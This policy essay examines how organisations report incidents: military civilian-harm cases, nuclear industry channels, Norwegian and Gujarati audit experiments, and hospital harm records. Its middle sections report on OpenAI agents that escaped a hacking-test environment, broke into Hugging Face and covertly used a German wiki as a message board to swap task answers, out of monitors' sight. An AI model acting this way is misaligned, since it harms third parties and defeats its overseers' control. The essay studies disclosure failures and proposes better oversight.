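The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2025) then ordered several more inquiries. One examined whether the commander of the Dutch detachment had written a careful, complete and truthful report after the mission. The minister said he would not publish the result because it concerned an individual. Privacy matters in a disciplinary case, but the public also needs to know whether the first official account was false. The ministry could publish that finding and keep any punishment private, although anyone who knows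 who led the detachment could still identify him.

### Baghuz and Kabul

In March 2019 US aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, in Syria, as Islamic State was losing its last territory there. The military did not publicly acknowledge the strike until *The New York Times* investigated it in November 2021. The newspaper reported that an early internal assessment had counted about 70 dead and that an Air Force lawyer had raised the possibility of a war crime. US Central Command then said that the strike had killed about 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not classify the rest. A later Army review found no breach of the laws of war but criticised the handling of reports about the strike.

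In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an Afghan aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military at first called it a successful strike on an imminent car-bomb threat. It admitted the mistake 19 days later, after reporters had visited the house, interviewed relatives and found security-camera video of the aid worker loading water containers into his car.

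| Strike | First public account | Time to correction | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, June 2015 | No known civilian casualties | 4 years and 5 months | Journalists identified the strike as Dutch |
| Baghuz, March 2019 | None | 2 years and 8 months | A newspaper investigation drawing on insiders |
| Kabul, August 2021 | An imminent car-bomb threat stopped | 19 days | Reporters at the site, with video from outside the military |

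In each case the force corrected its account only after journalists had published theirs. The Kabul correction may have come fastest because reporters could reach the house within days, whereas Islamic State held Hawija for more than two years after the strike. The attention on America's withdrawal from Afghanistan must have helped too. We know of all these cases because journalists uncovered them, so they can't show how often armed forces correct themselves unprompted, or how many false accounts nobody has challenged.

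### American policy since 2022

Austin, then the US defence secretary, responded to years of such cases in August 2022 with a plan of 11 objectives and 133 actions (DoW Inspector General, 2026; the Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War). In December 2023 he approved a standing instruction, which the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes as a key part of carrying out the plan. The instruction has sections on how to respond to civilian harm and how to report it publicly (Department of Defense, 2023).

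By February 2025 the department had hired specialists, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and nearly finished a system for managing data on civilian harm. But the inspector general found that parts of the department had not fully carried out the plan.

Most of the specialists have since gone. The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre had 40 staff in January 2025, and the Department of War (2026) confirms that nine remained by the end of that September. The department also confirms that it had cut budgets and posts for this work across the department, though some commands kept a few people. The Intercept also reports that the Pentagon has scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Faster assessments could help families who have waited years for an answer, but software that uses only the military's own records will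 miss any harm the cameras did not capture.

The department's 2026 report still lists the 2023 instruction among its guidance. A policy can therefore remain in official guidance after the people who would apply it have left, and an outsider who checked only the rules would think little had changed.

### Building a line outside the command

An armed force could send each incident report simultaneously to the reporter's commander and to an office outside the command. The commander could add comments but couldn't edit or delay the second copy. The tired pilot's mention of fatigue would then reach somebody who didn't set the flying schedule, though she might still leave it out if she expected her commander to read the same text. She would also need a way to speak to that office privately, under a promise like the one safety investigators can give. The fate of the American centre shows the weakness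 of putting such an office under the defence secretary, who can shrink it. An office that parliament or Congress creates by law, funds separately and hears from directly would be harder to get rid of.

For civilian deaths, this office would also have to consider evidence from outside the military, such as hospital records, photographs and interviews with survivors. An enemy can fake or exaggerate such evidence, so the office can't believe every claim. But if staff reject a claim, they should have to record what they checked and why they rejected it, and "our records show no civilians" shouldn't be a sufficient reason.

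Footage needs protection from the moment of the strike. The system could automatically lock all video from the mission and from any later flight over the site, and send a copy to the outside office. It should also record who views, moves or tries to delete each file. A searchable index matters almost as much as the lock, because the Hawija footage survived for almost ten years but was no use to the inquiry that needed it. Storing video costs money and creates another target for spies, so the force might keep everything for a few years and then only the footage of strikes that somebody has questioned.

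Whoever judges the evidence should have had no part in approving, carrying out or supporting the strike. The usual objection is that few outsiders can read drone video or understand how a targeting team works. US accident rules deal with a similar problem. When a crash involves both military and civil aircraft, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent civilian agency, takes priority over the military safety investigation. The board can invite military experts to take part, but they can't help decide the probable cause. Drone operators could likewise explain what a blurred shape on the screen probably was, while someone else determines who died.

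Operators may speak more freely if the assessor can promise them confidentiality, and an operator who noticed a child just before the missile hit may especially need that promise. It should cover the operator's words, as it does for the mechanic after a crash. If it also covered the video, the number of dead or the assessor's conclusion, the force would again control whether the family learned what happened.

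## Connecting internal channels to regulators, affected parties and the public

An account of an incident already has several audiences, and an office outside the chain of command adds another. After the solvent spill, the operator tells the next shift, the plant's engineers may warn other companies that use the same alarm, the site manager notifies the regulator, and someone should tell the neighbours who smelled the fumes. Each audience can do something the others can't, and each gives the person reporting a different reason to withhold information.

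| Audience | What it usually gets told | What it can do | What people hold back from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Suspicions, names, guesses about the cause | Stop the pump, check the other alarms | Criticism of a boss or a friend |
| A confidential industry body | Causes and near misses, in technical detail | Warn other plants, shame a poor performer in front of its peers | Anything a competitor could use |
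| The regulator | Reportable facts, once managers have classified them | Inspect, order changes, impose fines | Admissions of fault, early guesses |
| The injured party | What happened to them, often late | Protect themselves, supply evidence, claim damages | Anything a court could read as accepting liability |
| The public | A summary or a press statement | Put pressure on the company and its regulator, spot similar cases | Doubts, embarrassing details, facts that would help an attacker |

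The people harmed by an incident are the easiest to leave uninformed. If a plant leaks fumes, a neighbour can't inspect or fine it, and the company's lawyers may think that warning her invites a lawsuit. But she may be the only person who can limit the harm, by closing her windows or telling a doctor what she breathed in.

### Two channels in the nuclear industry

US nuclear plants report to two bodies. The NRC takes their telephone reports and publishes most of them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operating companies fund, also collects accounts of what went wrong, but shares them with its members, not the public.

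The companies founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A similar incident had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was unharmed because it was at low power. An engineer at the company that designed it wrote a memo warning that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The memo circulated within the company for more than a year, but nobody had sent the plants new instructions when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators there made the same mistake.

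INPO now evaluates each plant about every two years, using a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, interviews them and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

The best-known test of whether confidentiality makes people more candid was a court case. INPO gave the NRC copies of its event reports on condition that the agency did not pass them on, and a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested them under the freedom of information law. INPO argued that plant staff spoke frankly because they expected confidentiality. The campaigners objected that the NRC could order the companies to hand over the information, but the court left that choice to the agency. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit let the NRC withhold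 the reports. The NRC evidently thought it would learn more from voluntary reports. However, the evidence that confidentiality encouraged candour came from people who wanted the reports kept secret, as it did in the Air Force's defence of safety privilege.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows the harm this secrecy can do. INPO criticised the plant in private for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 history of INPO, Joseph Rees argues that the institute's influence depends on the NRC's power to punish. INPO's private criticism of Peach Bottom worked only after the NRC had acted, and people living nearby could not read any of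 it before then.

Two channels are also less independent than they look if both rely on information from the plant's operator. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Neither INPO, the industry's own safety body, nor the NRC, the federal regulator, had caught it. The operator later admitted that its staff had misled the NRC about inspections at the plant, and paid $28 million.

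AI developers would find a body like INPO harder to run. Most electricity companies had regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost nothing by telling one another about a faulty valve. AI companies compete with one another, and a company that explains how its model got out of a test also reveals how it trains and tests models.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The failure to pass on information began inside OpenAI. The table draws on OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report it published the same day.

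| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a message board; they advise that the test need not stop | On-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after a server fails | The leaders of the response, who don't know about the message board |
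| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

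Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the injured company within a day and the public within two, far quicker than the 29 days it took in the Medicare case. The earlier problem was internal reporting. By 5 July, two groups of employees had seen agents passing messages to one another, but neither observation had reached the people deciding whether the tests were safe to restart.

Each group may have had a sensible reason to treat what it saw as minor. A research team could have taken the messages for an interesting quirk of training, on-call staff only had to decide whether to stop one test, and the July responders had a broken server to repair. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Apparently nobody was responsible for putting the observations together.

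It's impossible to know whether better escalation would have prevented the intrusion. The leaders might have made the same decision as the on-call staff, and the agents found a new way out after OpenAI rebuilt the server. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged security staff more than a day before the intrusion, but the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve that monitoring.

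OpenAI and Hugging Face, the injured party, each held part of the evidence, and neither could have identified the culprit so quickly alone. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. When OpenAI made contact again on 20 July about some stolen login credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

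Everyone else had to wait for details. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in the coming weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had still given no date and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. The full account came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice, along with an independent report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

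OpenAI's two accounts of that day differ in small but telling ways. The blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits a failing, while the technical report says only that they "could have". The blog post also omits the alert of 27 June, so someone who read only that version wouldn't know that responders had found a message board two weeks before the intrusion and let the test continue. The simplest explanation is that different people edited the two documents. OpenAI did publish the damaging fact in the technical report, but far more people will read a blog post than a 38-page report.

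### What outsiders found on a German wiki

DseWiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. In 2026 OpenAI's agents added roughly 17,000 posts, using the site to swap answers to the tasks OpenAI had set them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the dates. The first post went up on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages. On 21 June somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would, and the posts stopped the next day.

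OpenAI told the public nothing until September. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the open web for stray agents. As Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, they had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

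Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and the June visits suggest they may have known for longer. If the visitor understood what was on the pages, the company kept quiet for 75 days. But a single employee may have looked at the site without telling anyone senior. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, OpenAI's statement didn't say what the company had known or when.

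OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to write up in papers and in the documents it publishes with new models. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes failures that staff saw while using a model internally. The Hugging Face intrusion had harmed the security of two companies, so it went through the security process and became public quickly, whereas OpenAI regarded the wiki as another instance of behaviour it had already documented.

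This argument has some merit. The wiki was almost abandoned, and a company that announced every odd thing a model did in training would bury the important cases. But Stan argues that OpenAI was publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances. A paper about agents that communicate without permission helps researchers, but it doesn't tell a moderator deleting pages by hand whose agents they are or whom to call. The label also made a pattern harder to see. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, OpenAI said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion and didn't belong in a report on it. Even if the events had separate causes, a reader who knew about both would have been less likely to see the July intrusion as a freak accident.

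The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. The EU code that OpenAI signed has deadlines, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that they don't cover this kind of event. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. If so, OpenAI told the Commission about the wiki incident but not the members of Congress who had asked.

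### Lawyers at the join

Reuters also cited four people who said that attempts to widen OpenAI's internal review had met opposition inside the company, including from legal advisers, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the story, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it see the findings before publication.

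Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute, because the sources are anonymous and may have grievances, and the company has a stake in the outcome. OpenAI's denial is also narrower than the allegation. Nolan describes employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, but the denial concerns only lawyers.

Lawyers can have good reasons for limiting an inquiry. An investigation that keeps growing may never finish, and careless speculation in an email can make a company lose a lawsuit it deserves to win. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says that outside experts, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, worked to assist its lawyers. Companies often do this because it can keep the experts' work confidential in court. The arrangement didn't stop OpenAI from publishing a detailed account, but readers can't tell whether it left out anything the experts found.

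A company could let its lawyers advise on what to say about liability but give them no veto over which facts people look for. A lawyer or executive who refuses a request to widen a review should record the request, the date and the reason. An inspector could then use that record to quickly resolve a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

### When a duty to report discourages writing

Staff may write fewer internal notes if they know that outsiders will read them. Suppose staff at the solvent plant write 40 notes a year raising concerns, ten of them serious, and the manager passes three of the serious ones to the regulator. A new rule then sends every note to the regulator automatically, and staff respond by writing half as many of each kind. The regulator now gets five serious warnings instead of three, but the plant's engineers, who used to read all ten, also get only five.

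Automatic forwarding therefore helps the regulator if staff still write a larger share of notes than managers used to pass on, but it hurts the engineers whenever staff write less. The plant can avoid much of this damage by forwarding only the facts in a note, such as which alarm was off and for how long, and keeping the writer's guesses about causes inside the plant until the investigation ends. Facts are harder to leave out, because the engineers need them to fix the alarm.

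It is uncertain how much disclosure outside the company would deter people from writing reports. Denmark's aviation reports halved after the authority had to publish them, but those reporters feared prosecution as well as embarrassment. Staff at an AI company probably fear their employer most. Those who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October may worry more about how their managers will react to a report than about how a regulator will.

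### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI set out a procedure for such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited to collect several cases into one report.

Any OpenAI employee may now flag a case and ask the company to consider making it public. Safety and alignment technical staff investigate the case, decide whether to disclose it and check whether anyone outside the company needs a private warning first. An employee who disagrees with their decision can appeal to senior leadership. Each published report should cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. Cases go onto one of three tracks, described in Fried and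 Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, and in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, especially if it involves third parties | None |

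The first two tracks should be a real improvement if OpenAI keeps to them. OpenAI published six older cases alongside the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of them, and the gaps between discovery and publication were 38, 69 and 114 days. Twelve business days, by comparison, is a little over two weeks. OpenAI also says it will publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour, which removes one of the most common excuses for waiting. Had the framework been in place in June, an employee who saw the wiki would have had a form to fill in and a right to an answer.

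The third track, for complex cases, is the weak point. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track. The wiki incident probably would have too, since the wiki belonged to someone else. The cases that affect outsiders most therefore have no deadline. Anyone who wants more time has a reason to call a case complex, just as railway managers had a reason to find light duties for an injured worker.

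Outlook India's *You Are Freed* reports that OpenAI may delay even its first public notice if a model discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, because publishing at once would help attackers. Otherwise, OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold technical details from the public. It doesn't explain why the delay should have no limit, and it is no reason to put off a private call to the company whose systems the model entered. The six- and twelve-day targets concern publication, so a company in Hugging Face's position wouldn't know from them when to expect that call.

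OpenAI also controls everything that happens before publication. The process begins when an employee flags a case, so a case that nobody flags has no deadline. OpenAI's staff judge which cases warrant disclosure, using criteria that the company says it wants to make more objective. Appeals go to the executives with the most to lose from an embarrassing report. Outsiders cannot see the cases that OpenAI decided not to publish. The company could fix this last problem with little effort by releasing quarterly counts of how many cases employees flagged, how many it published or rejected, and how long the oldest case has been on the third track.

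Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that the first six reports did not cover every case OpenAI knew about, and that the company had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties revealed them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another batch a month later, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them. A publication deadline can't make a company discover incidents sooner, but it's a good sign that OpenAI published cases this serious without waiting for a journalist to reveal them.

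### Disclosures by other developers

Other AI developers have reported incidents late, as OpenAI did. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents in recent months, each of them months after the event. The four companies have different owners and safety policies, so the delays probably have a shared cause. None of them gains much by being first to disclose a failure that its competitors may also be having in private.

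The number of incidents each company has published doesn't show which is safest, just as a count of pilots' reports doesn't show how safe flying is. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared disclosure standard. Without one, the companies aren't counting the same things.

Delays would be easier to compare if every report gave the date of the event, the date the developer discovered it, the date it told the people affected and the date of publication. Readers could then work out how long each stage took. For the Hugging Face intrusion, those dates are 11, 19, 20 and 21 July. For the wiki, OpenAI has not supplied the date it discovered the event or the date it told the people affected.

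### Rules for the joins

The first requirement is that warnings move upwards without anyone having to decide whether they are important. A developer can list observable signs, such as an agent contacting another agent outside its permitted tools or reaching a network it should not. Each sighting goes to a named person with the power to stop the work, and a second sighting of the same sign goes one level higher. Under this rule, the team that saw the message board in late May would have had to report it. The alert of 27 June would then have counted as a second sighting and gone to someone above the on-call staff.

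OpenAI has adopted part of this. It says responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the alert was true and the staff let the test run anyway, so the new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. The company should therefore decide which signs are severe before an alert arrives, when nobody has a test to finish. False alarms will interrupt some expensive work, but the company can limit the disruption by making pauses short and easy to reverse.

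Staff also need a way to appeal when a manager doesn't act on a warning. Appealing to senior leadership helps only when a middle manager is the obstacle. OpenAI's parent foundation has a board committee that oversees safety and security, which would be a better place to send appeals if it has its own staff to investigate them. Staff also need a route outside the company. NRC inspectors work at every operating US nuclear plant, so workers there can raise concerns with them in person. AI developers have no on-site inspectors, and an employee who wants to reach a regulator has to work out which one to contact and whether the law protects employees who do so.

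Every account of an incident should draw on a single record of dated, numbered facts. The regulator sees every entry, while the blog post, the letter to Congress and the notice to the injured party can each leave some out. Whoever drafts a shorter version lists the entries it omits and the reason for each. Under this rule, the person drafting OpenAI's blog post would have had to record why it left out the alert of 27 June. That the alert was too technical for a general reader might have been a fair reason, and the regulator could have judged whether it was. Opinions about fault and liability would stay separate from the facts, as on the incident form.

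The company should notify the people affected directly, by a separate deadline, however it classifies the event (security, research or something else). The notice can be short, but it should say what the company's system did and when, which accounts or pages it touched, and who can answer questions at any hour. A good test is whether the recipient could do anything with the information. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and the wiki's moderator could have stopped wondering who was attacking his site. In early September, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI was still notifying parties that its models had affected in lesser ways. A standard email weeks earlier would probably have been enough for most of them.

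A company may hesitate to disclose an incident because the recipient could go to the press first. It could reasonably ask the recipient to stay silent for a few days if publication would expose other people to a flaw that hasn't been fixed. Otherwise the recipient should be free to talk, and a company worried about this can publish its own account the same day.

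## Checking reports against evidence the reporter does not control

A deadline, a detailed form or a reduced penalty for confessing works only if the company thinks that somebody might discover a late, slanted or missing report. The manager of the solvent plant has little reason to put the bypassed alarm in his timeline if nobody outside will read the maintenance log. Checking makes detection more likely, which raises the expected penalty for staying silent. It also protects honest companies. A plant that reports 30 near misses looks worse than a neighbour that reports three, unless someone can show that the neighbour had 30 as well.

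Reports are best checked against evidence that the reporter did not write, select or store. An inspector who reads the maintenance log relies on the technicians who wrote it, and also on the manager's choice of pages if the manager copied only some of them. Hospital records, a neighbour's photographs or a contractor's invoice for repairs are harder for plant staff to influence, although each shows only part of an incident.

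### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

Inspectors tend to visit companies they already suspect, which makes it hard to measure how much companies leave out of their own accounts. Norway's environmental agency avoided this problem by choosing firms at random. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, describes the test, which he helped to set up. It covered about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia and had to follow rules on hazardous substances. Between 2008 and 2010 the agency carried out 534 audits. In 420 of them the firm filled in a form and posted it back, and in the other 114 an official visited and filled in the same form.

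The visits revealed at least one violation 54% of the time, and the self-audits 30%. Because chance decided which firms got a visit, both groups should have broken the rules about equally often. The self-audits therefore missed at least 44% of the firms in breach. (The paper says that self-audits detected violations in 80% fewer firms, but it is the visits that detected them in 80% more.)

Telle calls this evasion but accepts that some firms may not have understood the rules, and that visits may reveal different kinds of violations. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the self-audits may have missed mostly small ones. But the agency didn't get the information in either case, whether the firms were hiding it or had never looked for it.

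The agency also warned some randomly chosen firms by letter that audits would become much more frequent. The letter had no effect on violations, but actual audits reduced them. The agency found violations at 26% of firms it had audited the year before and 41% of those it hadn't. Visits had more than twice the effect of self-audits. Telle suspects the letter failed because the agency usually answered a first violation with a warning, so firms had little to lose from being caught. Other regulators that only announce more checks may see little effect for the same reason.

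### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

Few regulators can inspect every company, so many let companies hire private auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has required this of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor measures a plant's pollution three times a year and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. To keep auditors honest, the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

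Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
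- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old rules, where the auditors weren't expecting it. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in the band. Across all pollutants, the auditors had wrongly passed 29% of readings.

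The new rules cut false passes by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of the plants under the new rules in the band for particles, while the engineers found 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants where the fund paid them, so the improvement came mainly from the changed incentives, not from attracting more honest auditors.

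Pollution fell too. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. More truthful audits might have changed little if nobody had acted on them.

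The experiment can't show which of the rules mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the timing of the bonus was not random. Each rule probably also depended on the others to work. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a lenient one would get more work. If the fee were below the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements.

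Re-checking even one reading in five can strongly deter falsification. If each reading has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten of them runs an 89% risk that the engineers will repeat at least one. A single mismatch proves little, since pollution varies from week to week, but that variation wouldn't explain why an auditor's readings are usually lower than the engineers'.

However, the scheme did not get more plants to file reports. In the first year, 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit report, compared with 26% under the old ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Better auditors made the reports more accurate, but the regulator still needed another way to get reports from the remaining plants.

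### Automatic air monitors in China

Automatic recording can also remove the auditor. Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and local officials wanted good figures. From 2013 the country built a network of about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations. Cities switched over on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses this to compare readings just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed up.

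The air can't have become 35% dirtier on the day each city changed its equipment. The study's working paper found that poorer cities had under-reported more, which wouldn't be easy to explain if the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones. The false figures had also apparently led people to buy too little protection by making it seem unnecessary. In *Replication*, Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney summarise the original result as a 200% rise in online searches for face masks once the readings were automatic.

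*Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a set of slides discussing a later study, describes how under-reporting then returned through the contracts for running the monitors. Local authorities formed ties with the firms they hired, so the weakness was now in who chose the contractor rather than who recorded the readings. Random assignment addressed this problem in Gujarat.

The solvent plant's level recorder has similar weaknesses. It helps the regulator most if each reading goes straight to a server outside the plant, where the manager can't edit it and new data don't overwrite old. The manager could still unplug the recorder or let it drift out of calibration. A gap in the data should therefore be reportable in itself, and somebody the plant didn't choose should test the instrument. The recorder also doesn't record what was on the handover sheet, so it can show that the tank overfilled but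 not why nobody expected it to.

### Estimating how many incidents go unreported

A regulator that can't observe everything can still estimate how much it is missing by comparing two lists. Suppose an industry's companies report 40 incidents in a year, and inspectors working independently find 30, of which 12 are among the 40. The companies had therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents the inspectors found, or 40%. If the inspectors' 30 are typical of all incidents, the 40 reports are also 40% of the total, so the total is 100. In general:

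total incidents ≈ reports × independent finds ÷ incidents on both lists = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 42 that nobody recorded. Because the inspectors' list has only 30 incidents, chance alone makes the estimated completeness rate quite rough. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't remove a bias in the method. The calculation assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to appear on the second. In practice, a fire visible across town will probably be on both lists, while an alarm bypassed for a few hours on a Sunday may be on neither. The table shows how the same totals could arise in an industry with 180 incidents.

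| Type of incident | Actual number | Reported | Found by inspectors | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Quiet | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The regulator sees only the last three columns. If it uses the totals, it will again conclude that there were 100 incidents and that companies reported 40% of them, when they reported 22%. The estimated reporting rate is too high because the conspicuous incidents inflate the overlap.

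The regulator can do better by estimating each type separately, which gives 30 conspicuous incidents (20 × 15 ÷ 10) and 150 quiet ones (20 × 15 ÷ 2). But the figure of 150 depends on only two matches, and a third would have cut it to 100. Choosing inspection sites at random also helps, as does keeping the companies' reports from the inspectors until they have finished. An inspector who knows where the reported incidents were will find those first, which inflates the overlap again.

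The bias can also make reporting look worse than it is. This happens when inspectors stay away from companies that have reported, as the EPA's tended to, because they then find few of the reported incidents. It also happens when poor records stop staff from recognising that two entries describe one event. No calculation can count a kind of incident that could never appear on either list, such as an odourless leak at a plant with no sensor.

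### Harm that hospitals did not record

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) made this kind of comparison for hospitals. Reviewers looked for harm from care in the medical records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The office then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked up each event.

In the latest round, reviewers identified 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The hospitals had missed 49% of them, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The title of HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* refers to the 49%, but the hospitals had definitely captured only about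 35%. The true share captured is between 35% and 51%, depending on the unclear cases. There may have been so many unclear cases partly because the hospitals were asked about events from five years earlier.

TechTarget notes that an earlier review, published in 2012, found that hospitals missed 86% of events. The 2025 figure is much lower, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The title of the 2012 report refers to incident reporting systems, whereas the 2025 review also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other kinds of surveillance. OR Manager (2025) reports that hospitals in the later review most often detected events by going through medical records by hand. Some of the gain may therefore have come from hospitals checking their own records rather than from nurses and doctors reporting more.

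The most common reason hospitals gave for missing events, at 46%, was that staff hadn't considered the event to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. OR Manager lists the other reasons hospitals gave: they couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's illness (about 20%), they had no procedure for reporting it (16%), their systems should have flagged it (8%), and it appeared after the patient had gone home (4%).

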